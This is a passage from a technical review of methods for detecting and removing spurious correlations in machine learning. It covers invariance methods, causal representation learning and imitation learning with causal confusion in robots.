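Whether this finds the intended features depends on Z. Let H(Y | A) be the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once A is known. The paper requires two things:

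1. H(Y | intended features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | intended features), for every ρ. Once the intended features are known, the time or place adds nothing about the label.
2. For each spurious feature, H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, for some ρ and some C greater than zero. Some way of splitting the data by time or place must change that feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient under further assumptions, such as that each feature adds some information about the label. They also prove that the conditions are necessary for their method. If the first fails, the method can discard intended features, and if the second fails, it can keep spurious ones. The guarantee covers features that a model can select one by one and, under stronger conditions, linear mixtures of them, but not features that a deep network first has to extract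 from pixels.

In a simulation, ZIN's performance depended heavily on the choice of Z. Each example had a position on a map, and the confound's reliability changed from 99.9% to 80% along one map coordinate but not along the other. ZIN scored 77.2% in its worst test environment when Z was the coordinate along which reliability changed, and 16.8% when Z was the other. Someone who knew nothing about the confound would find the two coordinates equally plausible.

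Real data give weaker evidence. In one task, models classified land cover from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, against 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to its violating the first condition, since climate is directly informative about land cover. However, EIIL scored 64.8% with no auxiliary variable, so its assumption may have been roughly right for this dataset.

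In another test, models had to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs selected so that most women were smiling and most men were not. ZIN was given up to seven other annotations, such as blond hair and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM given gender. The inferred environments differed in how strongly smiling correlated with gender, so the annotations must have carried some information about gender. Designers who had never thought of gender could have benefited from ZIN if someone had annotated the faces for other reasons.

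A split Z of the training data violates the first condition if it is built freely from the labels, or from inputs and labels together. In the simplest case, every example with label 0 goes in one environment and every example with label 1 goes in the other. The environment then determines the label whatever the features are, so even the intended features look unstable. This result also applies to EIIL, which assigns each training example to an environment individually, with access to its label.

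The strict claim fails here, as it did for IRM, because a time stamp can be enough and does not identify the confound. In a simulation where a confound became less reliable halfway through the data, ZIN used the time of each example and scored 85.4% in its worst test environment, close to the 85.5% that IRM scored with the true environments. The designers still have to judge that time is related to the label only through the intended features, and in particular that it is neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label. That judgment requires knowledge of the intended features rather than of the confound.

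### An assumption about which correlation is stronger

Graph data, meaning networks of nodes and links such as molecules, often lacks information about time and place. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove the same impossibility for graphs. The intended feature is one part of the graph, and the spurious feature is another part that tends to accompany it. In their example, the intended part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the two environments are pooled, each part disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and swapping the parts leaves the data unchanged.

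Instead of using side information, Chen and colleagues propose an assumption they call variation consistency, under which the same part must be more strongly correlated with the label in every environment. This rules out their example, where the spurious part predicts the label better in one environment and worse in the other. They consider the assumption realistic for molecules, because the stronger correlation with the label seldom switches between a functional group such as –OH and the scaffold it is attached to.

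They also claim that the assumption resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but both processes in the counterexample satisfy the assumption and still produce the same pooled data. If shape is the intended feature, colour predicts better in both environments, at 80% and 90% against 75% for shape. If colour is intended, colour again predicts better in both, at 85% against 80% and 70% for shape.

An assumption about which correlation is stronger would settle this example. Two earlier methods for graphs make such an assumption. DisC is designed for cases where the confound is the better predictor, and CIGA for cases where the intended part is. Chen and colleagues designed GALA to handle both. It trains an ordinary model, separates the graphs the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the part that graphs of the same class share across the two sets.

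The theorem behind GALA seems to depend mainly on an added condition that, given the label, the spurious parts in one set carry no information about those in the other. In the digit example, the ordinary model would use colour. Separating the examples by whether colour predicts the label correctly leaves shape agreeing with the label 75% of the time in both sets. The separation therefore helps if colour is the confound but does not expose shape if shape is the confound, and nobody can tell from the pooled data which one is.

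GALA still did well in experiments. On synthetic graphs where the confound was the better predictor (90% against 80%), it scored 76.4%, compared with 51.4% for ordinary training. Where the intended part was the better predictor (80% against 60%), it scored 84.3%, compared with 77.3%. But no two of the four synthetic datasets were the same except for swapping the confound and the intended part, so these tests did not include the ambiguity that the impossibility proof is about. On six real datasets of drug activity, GALA beat ordinary training by between 0.8 and 3.8 points.

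### A confound that never varies

Knowing which environment each image came from is also not enough if the confound behaves the same way in every environment. Suppose shape is the intended feature, the environments are known, and each image also has a small dot on its left or right edge. The dot's side agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments and, given the label, is independent of the other features.

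| Feature | Agreement in environment 1 | Agreement in environment 2 | Agreement in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (intended) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Dot | 90% | 90% | 10% |

IRM can reject colour, but it keeps both shape and the dot. When they disagree, the dot is more likely to match the label, so the model's predictions follow the dot. The model scores 90% in both training environments, which looks like an improvement on the 75% available from shape. If the dot matches the label only 10% of the time in deployment, the model's accuracy drops to 10%.

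The dot has the same effect as the unnoticed writing habit in the reward model, and a better invariance method would not remove it. Lin and colleagues prove this for their own method, as the case where their second condition fails. Chen and colleagues also require every spurious part of a graph to change its relation to the label between at least two environments. They point out that otherwise no graph-learning algorithm can separate that part from the intended one, even with marks.

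In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a model in which each spurious feature equals the label multiplied by some strength, plus noise. If these strengths are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the intended features. Designers who know about a confound can look for environments in which it varies, but those who haven't anticipated it will have such environments only by chance.

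### How many environments IRM needs

Even when every confound varies, a few environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study inputs that mix intended features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with spurious features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure must come from the invariant risk minimization (IRM) objective. When the mixture and the model are linear, the predictor that uses only the intended features is IRM's best solution if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

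With fewer environments, changes in one spurious feature can offset changes in another. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two spurious features, A and B, each equal the label times a strength, plus noise that is the same in every environment. In environment 1, the strengths are 1 for A and 3 for B. In environment 2, they are 3 for A and 1 for B. Each feature is unstable alone, but A + B has strength 4 in both environments, so IRM can keep the sum. A third environment in which both strengths are 1 would rule out the sum, because its strength there is 2. In general, each environment imposes one equation on such a combination, and a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than spurious dimensions.

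This may be why two environments were enough for the coloured digits, where colour is the only confound. With 100 spurious dimensions, IRM would need 101 environments. The earlier guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues, which they called pessimistic, would require more than 110 if there were also 10 intended dimensions. Below the threshold, the learned predictor may not be close to the intended one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the intended one wherever the spurious combination is predictive enough.

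For non-linear models, they construct a predictor that uses only the intended features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows, so distinguishing it from the predictor that IRM is meant to find would take exponentially many examples. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it gives the same answers as the ordinarily trained model, and almost all of those answers are wrong if the spurious correlations have reversed strongly enough. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would look nearly optimal, but not that training a real network would produce it.

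Counting environments can also mislead, since a hundred nearly identical hospitals add little to two. Zhou and colleagues derive how many examples per environment their linear model needs:

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

The number of intended dimensions is k, the total number of dimensions is d, the number of environments is |E|, and γ measures how much the confounds' behaviour differs between environments. No method can guarantee a small error with fewer than half of n* examples, but some method succeeds with more than twice n*. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of environments without changing γ halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. The formula assumes that every spurious direction varies across the environments, so a large change in one confound cannot make up for a lack of change in another.

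In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of intended features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. The evidence from CelebA photographs is harder to interpret, because the setting that Zhou and colleagues treat as more diverse also had a weaker confound. Moving to that setting raised IRM's accuracy on the worst group from 82% to 90%, but ordinary training improved even more, from 76% to 89%.

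Sufficient variation still doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm will find the intended features. Zhou and colleagues construct data from which an exhaustive search could identify these features using a manageable number of examples. Any efficient algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is intractable.

### Worst cases and the actual world

The cases these proofs rely on may be rare. Theorem 1 shows that a different process could have produced the same data, but not how likely it is that one did. EIIL's assumption fails on MCOLOR, a dataset that researchers built to make it fail. The assumption might hold for most confounds that arise in practice, in which case EIIL would usually work. Finding out would require observing real confounds.

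The simulations by Zhou and colleagues are an easier case. By default they have 16 spurious features and only four environments, far fewer than the 17 the general condition would require, yet under favourable settings the share of intended features identified reached 100%. Each simulated feature was a separate variable, so confounds could not be concealed in combinations of variables, as A and B are above. The paper lists other kinds of structure that help, such as intended features that involve only a few variables, or confounds whose correlations with the label visibly change between environments.

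It suggests that the coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet the last of these conditions, while image datasets with subtler differences may not. However, researchers already knew about the confound in each of these three tests.

The proofs give more support to the weaker claim that every remedy needs some side information. Any method that receives only inputs and labels and works on CMNIST must fail on data like MCOLOR, so its success on CMNIST depends on an assumption from outside the data. But if such assumptions don't count as side information, EIIL's result on CMNIST is a counterexample to the claim.

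In the proofs, a feature also counts as intended if it causes the label or has a stable relation to it, whatever the model's designers wanted. A method that correctly identified colour as the stable feature in MCOLOR would not help someone who wanted a model to classify digits by shape.

Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how much the environments differ before attributing a failure to the algorithm. For each feature a model has learnt, the measure is the difference between its highest and lowest correlation with the label across environments. If these differences are typically small, more varied environments will usually help more than additional data from similar ones. In the example with the dot, this check would pick out colour. It would give zero for both shape and the dot, so someone would have to look at the images to see which of the two the model should use.

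## Whether the variables themselves can be learned from data

A search through candidate variables works only if the variables are separate, and raw images and text don't come divided into variables. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover the variables from the raw input, so that designers don't have to list them. De Haan and colleagues used a learned representation of this kind for Atari games. If the approach worked in general, the recovered variables could include a confound that nobody anticipated.

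### Hidden variables and a mixing function

The usual set-up assumes that a small number of hidden variables, V₁ to Vₙ, produce each input. A causal graph records which of them affect which others. A *mixing function* f turns their values into the pixels or words that the model receives:

X = f(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The learner gets only X, and has to find a way to undo f and reconstruct the graph.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) give a physical example in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They used a light tunnel, a long chamber with red, green and blue LEDs at one end, a camera, and two polarising filters on rotating frames in between. The hidden variables are the three brightness settings and the two filter angles. The optics and camera act as the mixing function, which turns these variables into the photograph, X. Because the experimenters set the five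 controls themselves, they can compare any variables a method recovers with the true ones.

### Why photographs alone are not enough

Take just the red and green settings, and suppose someone draws both independently from the same bell curve. Each photograph could also be described by two other numbers:

A = (red + green) / √2
B = (red − green) / √2

A is roughly the overall brightness, and B is the balance between the colours. On a chart with red on one axis and green on the other, A and B are the same points read along axes turned by 45 degrees. The cloud of points is circular, so it looks the same along the new axes, and A and B, like red and green, are independent and follow the same bell curve. For any function that makes photographs from red and green, another function can convert A and B back to red and green and then make exactly the same photographs. We therefore can't tell from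 the photographs, however many we have, which pair of numbers someone actually set.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this happens for any set of two or more independent continuous variables, not only those that follow bell curves. The proof stretches each variable's scale until the variable follows a bell curve, rotates the axes, and then undoes the stretching. There are infinitely many possible rotations, and each gives an equally good description. The difficulty resembles the one in *ZIN*, where two processes produced the same pooled data.

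The wrong description could be worse for a designer than no description. If red were the intended feature and green the confound, discarding either A or B would lose part of the intended feature and keep part of the confound.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. To see whether existing methods exploit it, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets whose true variables were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the variables. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, which sets the starting point of training.

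Some runs went well, but users would need the true variables to recognise them. When used on a new dataset and judged by a different score, the settings that had scored best on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 54.9% of trials, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

### Interventions whose targets nobody records

Suppose someone takes a second batch of photographs after turning up the red LED and leaving the green one alone. Only one variable has changed if the batches are described in terms of red and green, but both have changed if they are described in terms of A and B. A learner that assumes each batch differs in only one variable can therefore reject A and B, even if nobody recorded which LED was changed.

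von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that enough interventions of this kind identify all the variables. Their main theorem uses two batches per variable, in which someone set the same variable in two different ways. The proof compares how common a given photograph is in one batch with how common it is in the other. Everything the batches share cancels out of this ratio, including the mixing function and the behaviour of the other variables, so the ratio depends only on the variable that someone set.

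For instance, suppose the red setting follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both batches, with mean 0 in the first and mean 1 in the second. A photograph is then exp(red − ½) times as common in the second batch as in the first, and the logarithm of that ratio is the red setting minus a half. A learner that could estimate the ratio accurately would recover the red setting without being told about red.

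The guarantee has several conditions:

- Each intervention acts on one variable and is *perfect*, meaning that it cuts the variable off from all its usual causes. The two interventions on a variable must also differ across its whole range.
- The learner knows which two batches have the same target, though not what the target is. The tunnel's five controls would need at least ten batches.
- The mixing function is the same in every batch, smooth, reversible and free of noise. It can otherwise take any form.
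- The learner knows how many hidden variables there are.
- The causal effects in the graph don't happen to cancel each other out.

With only two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough, provided the learner also has a batch of data it knows is free of interventions and the distributions are not finely tuned to one another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable would also be enough with more than two variables.

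Perfect interventions are hard to achieve, but weaker ones may not settle which variables are the hidden ones. Suppose the green setting equals the red setting plus some variation of its own, and every intervention on green changes only that variation. The data would fit equally well if the second hidden variable were that variation rather than green, in which case the graph would have no link from red to the second variable.

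Other proofs relax some of these conditions and add different ones. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, don't need to know the number of hidden variables and use at most one intervention on each, but they mainly aim to recover the graph. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, need only a logarithmic number of interventions, each of which may change several variables at once. They also show how accurate the result is with limited data, which the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues does not. But they describe the mixing by a matrix, which is far simpler than what a camera does. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives the general condition that differences between environments can identify a representation only if the model restricts what may change.

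None of these proofs requires anyone to name or list the confound, so they are also counterexamples to the strict claim. But the designers still have to keep the batches separate and know that they differ in the permitted ways.

### Variables without names

Even when every condition holds, the theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues identifies the variables only up to their order and a rescaling of each. The red setting might be recovered as variable 4, with its scale reversed or unevenly stretched, and the graph's labels would be shuffled in the same way. They also prove that further interventions can't remove this ambiguity, although the strength of each causal influence is the same in every equivalent solution.

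Someone has to work out what each learned variable represents. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with 10,000 rendered images of balls and a seesaw, in which four hidden yes-or-no variables recorded, for example, whether a ball was in a tray. The method recovered the causal graph exactly, but the researchers still interpreted the variables themselves, by switching on one at a time and looking at which pixels became brighter. This is easy when a variable corresponds to a ball in one part of the picture, but it would not help with a feature that people can't perceive or describe.

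Someone must also judge whether the variable is unwanted, and no one can read that from the graph. If raters like a certain writing habit, even a correct graph that included the label would show that habit as a real cause of their choices.

### Variables that no intervention touched

If the experimenters changed the blue LED and the filters but never the red or green LED, the rotation argument would still apply to red and green. A and B would fit all the batches equally well, as long as red and green followed the same independent bell curves in every batch. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that variables that are not targeted by any intervention may not be uniquely recoverable.

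On simulated data, *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) gives a separate score to each variable that interventions changed, but evaluates the unchanged ones only as a block. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) also considers cases where a method may be able to identify a group of variables but can't separate its members. Identifying blocks helps a designer if the confound and the intended feature fall into different blocks, but helps little if they share one.

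An intervention on an unanticipated confound could happen only by accident, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. But a new scanner probably changes several variables at once, which would violate the assumption that each intervention acts on only one. It may also change how the same body maps to pixels, which would violate the assumption that the mixing function stays the same.

### Tests against known variables

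Researchers usually measure success with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They match each recovered variable with a true one and average the correlations, so a perfect result scores 1. Descriptions A and B from the rotation example score 0.71, although each is an equal mixture of red and green.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on the light tunnel, and all three failed. The first, contrastive causal representation learning, needs an intervention on every hidden variable. It was given 10,000 photographs from each of six environments, which together included interventions on all five controls. Its MCC was 0.285. The graphs it returned differed from the true one by 7.6 links on average, although five variables form only ten pairs.

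The experimenters had chosen the settings to match the method's assumptions about the hidden variables, so the problem probably lay in the mixing function. Different settings produced different images, and an ordinary network trained on the true settings could recover all five settings. But the method also assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, and in the tunnel the LEDs flicker and the sensors add noise. On images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, the MCC rose to 0.891 and the graph error fell to 2 links. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise.

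Noise doesn't explain the other two failures, because both methods gave similar results on simulated data. One of them, CITRIS, works on sequences, with a label at each step showing which control the experimenters had changed. It scored 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data, where 1 means that each learned variable perfectly predicts its own control. The third method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the LED colours from photographs paired with light readings, but not the filter angles from photographs paired with angle readings, even though those readings track the angles almost perfectly. Gamella and colleagues can't rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped these two methods.

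A failure on such a simple system is more informative than a success, because a method that works in the tunnel might still fail on hospital images. Experiments in the tunnel also can't test assumptions about how hidden variables cause one another in nature, because a computer generated its settings.

Unknown targets seem to be a much smaller problem once the variables have been measured. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) reports a test on data from the same kind of tunnel, but with ten variables already listed: three brightness settings, an electrical current and six light readings. The researchers labeled the environments but not the intervention targets. At its sparsest setting, their method found all 23 true causal links and added 4 false ones. The task and data differ from those of Gamella and colleagues, but the contrast suggests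 that extracting variables from pixels is the hard part.

Real systems with known hidden variables are rare, so most other tests use simulations. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a collection of realistic simulated scenes with known variables. On its scenes of falling objects, four earlier methods had MCCs between 0.129 and 0.438, according to *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026).

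A representation can score low and still retain most of the information about the true variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports a model with an MCC of only 0.36 but an R² of 0.92, where R² measures how well the learned representation predicts the true variables. The representation mixed the variables together. This may not matter for a model that only has to make predictions, but a designer who wants to remove one variable needs them separated.

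### Imitating an intervention with ordinary data

When no interventions are available, it may be possible to imitate one by selecting examples. *Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) proposes a method, FMI, that needs only one training environment. FMI first trains an ordinary model. It then draws a subsample in which half the examples that the model assigns to each class have label 0 and half have label 1, so the model's predictions are uncorrelated with the label. Finally, it trains a second model on the subsample.

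In a sample of 1,000 of the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label in 850 images and disagrees in 150. The first model learns colour. FMI then keeps the 150 images where colour is wrong and only 150 of those where it is right. In this subset colour no longer predicts the label, as if someone had set it at random, while shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time. The second model therefore learns shape, without anyone having to identify colour. FMI leaves the other 700 images unused.

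Like EIIL, FMI assumes that the first model learnt the confound, so it would discard colour here even if colour were the intended feature. Li and Xie propose checking this assumption by testing whether the relation between the first model's predictions and the label changes in a second environment. This check again requires data marked by environment, and it can't detect a confound whose relation to the label is the same in both environments.

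FMI did worse than ordinary training when the assumption failed. The digits came in three environments, and each was used in turn as the test set, with the other two used for training. In one case, colour strongly predicted the label in both training environments, but the relation reversed in the test environment. FMI scored 57.9%, against 10.0% for ordinary training. In another, colour had opposite relations to the label in the two training environments, so it was a weak signal overall, and FMI scored 27.0%, against 49.9%.

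Li and Xie acknowledge that their assumption doesn't hold in the second case and suggest that the smaller subsample may have hurt performance. But a shortage of examples should push accuracy towards 50%, the rate for guessing, not far below it. More likely, the subsampling weakened shape as a predictor and left the second model relying on colour. Just Train Twice, which also uses the first model's behaviour as a guide to the confound, shows a similar pattern, with 44.5% accuracy in the first case and 29.0% in the second.

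On the Waterbirds images, FMI averaged 64.8%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training and 68.6% for the best rival method. Li and Xie leave data with several spurious features to future work, because imitating interventions on all of them at once is not straightforward.

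## Experiments in which the learner may intervene

FMI only imitates an intervention, so if it picks the wrong feature as the confound, nothing in the training data corrects the error. A learner that can act has a better check, because it can try out a rule and see whether it works. De Haan and colleagues tested this on simulated versions of the brake-light problem.

### Planting a confound

The experiments used five tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, an expert program produced demonstrations, and a neural network learnt to predict the expert's action from the current state.

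In one version of each task, the network also received the expert's previous action as input. In MountainCar and Hopper, this action was an extra state variable at a position unknown to the learner, and in the games it appeared as a symbol on the screen. Experts often repeat their actions, so the previous action predicts the current one well. But a network that relies on it will mostly repeat its own previous action once it is in control.

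Networks that saw the previous action and networks that did not both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks took control, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they made smaller errors on the held-out demonstrations but earned lower rewards.

Statistics on the demonstrations could not identify the confound either. A standard test for causes measures whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the confound shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. By this test, none of the three would count as a cause, and the confound has the largest remaining value. The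 test fails because the car's previous state and action exactly determine its current state, so the current state adds no information, even though the expert relies on it.

### Searching through the subsets

The remedy has two steps. The first trains a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the variables:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of n variables, and G is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. Multiplying X by G entry by entry sets every variable marked 0 to zero. Training picks G at random from all 2ⁿ subsets, so the network learns how to act on each one. MountainCar has 3 variables and 8 subsets, while Hopper has 14 variables and 16,384 subsets.

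The second step finds the subset of variables that works. In *policy execution* mode, the learner picks a subset, acts on it for one episode and records the total reward. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method fits a linear formula in which including a variable raises or lowers the predicted reward by a fixed amount. If episodes that use the previous action tend to go badly, its weight falls and the search picks it less often. For Hopper, this means estimating 14 weights and a constant.

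In *expert query* mode, the learner collects states by acting and selects those where policies based on different subsets differ most in the actions they choose. It then asks the expert what to do in those states and favours the subsets whose policies match the answers. In the driving example, a state with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off would be useful, because a policy based on the light would choose a different action from one based on the road.

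Both modes found the right variables on MountainCar and Hopper and left out the previous action. Policy execution took tens of episodes and ended with better rewards than expert queries did.

The Atari games don't supply a list of variables, so De Haan and colleagues trained an encoder to compress each image into 30 numbers, or 50 for UpNDown, while encouraging each number to capture a separate property. The compression itself caused some of the loss in performance. Policy execution recovered the rest on Pong and UpNDown and improved results considerably on Enduro. To see what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers gave the discarded numbers random values and rebuilt the image. The symbol changed, but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

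Querying the expert was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. For instance, a Pong player could agree with the expert on almost every frame and still miss the ball.

They also tested blended variables by rotating MountainCar's three-variable state, so that each input became a fixed mix of the two true causes and the previous action. No subset of the inputs could then exclude the previous action, which was the confound, without also losing part of the true causes. After 30 episodes of policy execution, the average reward was −137 with separate variables and −145 with blended ones (closer to zero is better). After 20 expert queries, it was −140 with separate variables and −165 with blended ones. These figures come from one small task and have no error bars, so they are better evidence of the direction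 of the effect than of its likely size on images.

### What the search needed

Nobody told the learner which variable was the confound, so this is another counterexample to the strict claim. The search needed a list of separate variables that included the confound, a trustworthy signal of success, and permission to fail in the environment.

The comparisons with two older methods, neither of which needs separate variables, suggest that the list mainly reduces the number of trials the learner needs. In DAgger, the expert chooses actions for states that the learner's own policy reaches, and the learner retrains on those choices. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) adjusts the policy until its behaviour in the environment resembles the demonstrations.

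| Method | Needed besides demonstrations | Trials on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Subset search, policy execution | Separate variables, total reward, freedom to act | Tens of episodes |
| Subset search, expert queries | Separate variables, an expert to ask, freedom to act | Far fewer queries than DAgger, but only a partial recovery |
| DAgger | An expert to ask, freedom to act | Tens of thousands of queries |
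| GAIL | Freedom to act | About 1,500 episodes |

GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action in its input, but it never rose above chance on the Atari games.

The assumption that the learner has a list of variables is the first to fail when the variables are abstract. No sensor measures the honesty of an answer separately, and a learned representation may blend it with tone or length. Methods that do not need a list remain possible, but they require many more trials.

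Many of those trials can't be run because failures would do too much damage. De Haan and colleagues point out that a human driver can't be put into the dangerous situations a half-trained learner might reach, and they offer policy execution as the alternative. But that requires the learner itself to drive badly. Failures in a simulator do little damage, but a simulator can expose a confound only if the simulated world breaks the correlation as the real one would.

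When no expert can judge the result, the score becomes the weak point, because the subset search keeps whichever variables raise it. MountainCar's score is reliable because it depends on whether the car gets out of the valley. If the score came from the reward model that favours long answers, the search would keep length as a useful variable.

Even with all three, practice only exposes confounds that become unreliable during practice. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which does no harm as long as the two stay together. The previous action became unreliable as soon as the learner took control, because the learner was now choosing it. But the robot's own actions wouldn't separate the bowl from the cup, so someone else would have to move one of them.

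### Choosing only the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only by choosing the state in which each demonstration begins. They use no rewards and do not query the expert.

One of their tasks is CartPole, where a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. A coloured square in the corner of the image shows the previous action. The experimenters draw the starting position and angle at random. At the first moment, the expert hasn't yet responded to the starting state, so the square's colour is unrelated to it. The pole's place in the image and the expert's first few actions do depend on the starting state.

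For each observed variable, the method looks for some part of the starting state that is statistically linked both to that variable and to the expert's early actions. If there is none, it masks the variable from then on. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under their assumptions, this almost never masks a variable the expert uses. But the method can keep a variable the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a shadow that moved with the cart, because the shadow would depend on the starting state.

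On CartPole, the method masked only the variable that represented the square, and the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on images with the square covered by hand. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, it beat ordinary imitation but did worse than covering the confound by hand. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute this to imperfect separation of the variables, and they say the method's most significant limitation is that it needs separable confounds.

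The method still needs an expert to demonstrate the task from starting states spread over the whole range, which on a road would include the moment before a collision. It also needs measurements of the underlying state, such as the cart's position, which are easy to get from a simulator.

### Causal confusion in newer robots

Later work on robots mostly replaces one of these requirements with another. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) does not require a disentangled representation, but it assumes that each input dimension always describes the same component of the scene. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the human demonstrator looked, so it needs no list of confounds. It would presumably help less with a confound that people also look at, such as a car's dashboard.

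Most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, according to *BPP* (2026), because adding earlier ones often makes them worse. One reason is that the policies copy past actions, but long recordings also contain other irrelevant patterns. *BPP* uses a vision-language model to pick out the meaningful moments. *Workspace Models* (2026) adds that robot data are usually too scarce for a policy to learn from full histories without such help.

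More data has not been enough so far. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. Three such policies, when told to put a spoon on a towel, consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the training data.

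They trace this to how the collection is put together. Suppose it has two parts with no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each part. The strength of the link between task and viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the parts, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each part, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. However, the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which part a recording came from, so it still rules out half the tasks. Variety within the parts dilutes this shortcut, and only overlap between them removes it.

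An experiment with a real robot arm shows that little overlap may be needed. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot model, on demonstrations with one object filmed from one camera and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the robot stopped confusing the tasks, even though each original object still appeared from only one camera in training.

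Adding variety carelessly can do harm. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero. In both experiments, they already knew that viewpoint was the confound. They say they have not identified which correlations policies exploit in the full collection, so they could not design a "third object" for those.

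*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a newer policy, which never completed its instructed task when the viewpoints were swapped. The paper's method, DILL, learns from recordings altered in viewpoint, surroundings, camera type and image quality, and rewards features that stay the same across these changes. It raised success to 58%. On a broader test, DILL averaged 69.1% against 57.7% for the best rival, though the rival did better on unaltered scenes (95.3% against 81.6%). This test varied camera, lighting, background and image noise, which are close to the changes Kim and colleagues chose for training, so it provides little evidence about how DILL would handle other kinds of confound.

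*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) increases the influence of the spoken or written instruction during training and leaves the images unchanged. The designers need to know the intended feature, but they do not need to know the confound. This is feasible because the instruction reaches the robot as a separate input.

### Whether varied data can replace interventions

Language models learn mostly from a fixed body of text they did not help produce. AI safety researchers disagree about whether enough variety in such data could teach a model what causes what. If it could, designers would not need to arrange interventions.

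The opposing argument starts with variables missing from the model's inputs. Suppose a model uses a driver's wipers to predict whether the driver will slow down, but has no information about rain. Drivers with their wipers on slow down 90% of the time in rain and 20% of the time otherwise, when they are only cleaning the windscreen. In a wet region, where 90% of wiper use is in rain, drivers with their wipers on slow down 83% of the time. In a dry region, where 30% of wiper use is in rain, they slow down 41% of the time. A model trained on equal amounts of wiper use from both regions predicts 62%, which is wrong in each, and more data from the same regions won't change that. A system that used the correlation to choose actions would do worse still, since switching on the wipers doesn't slow the car.

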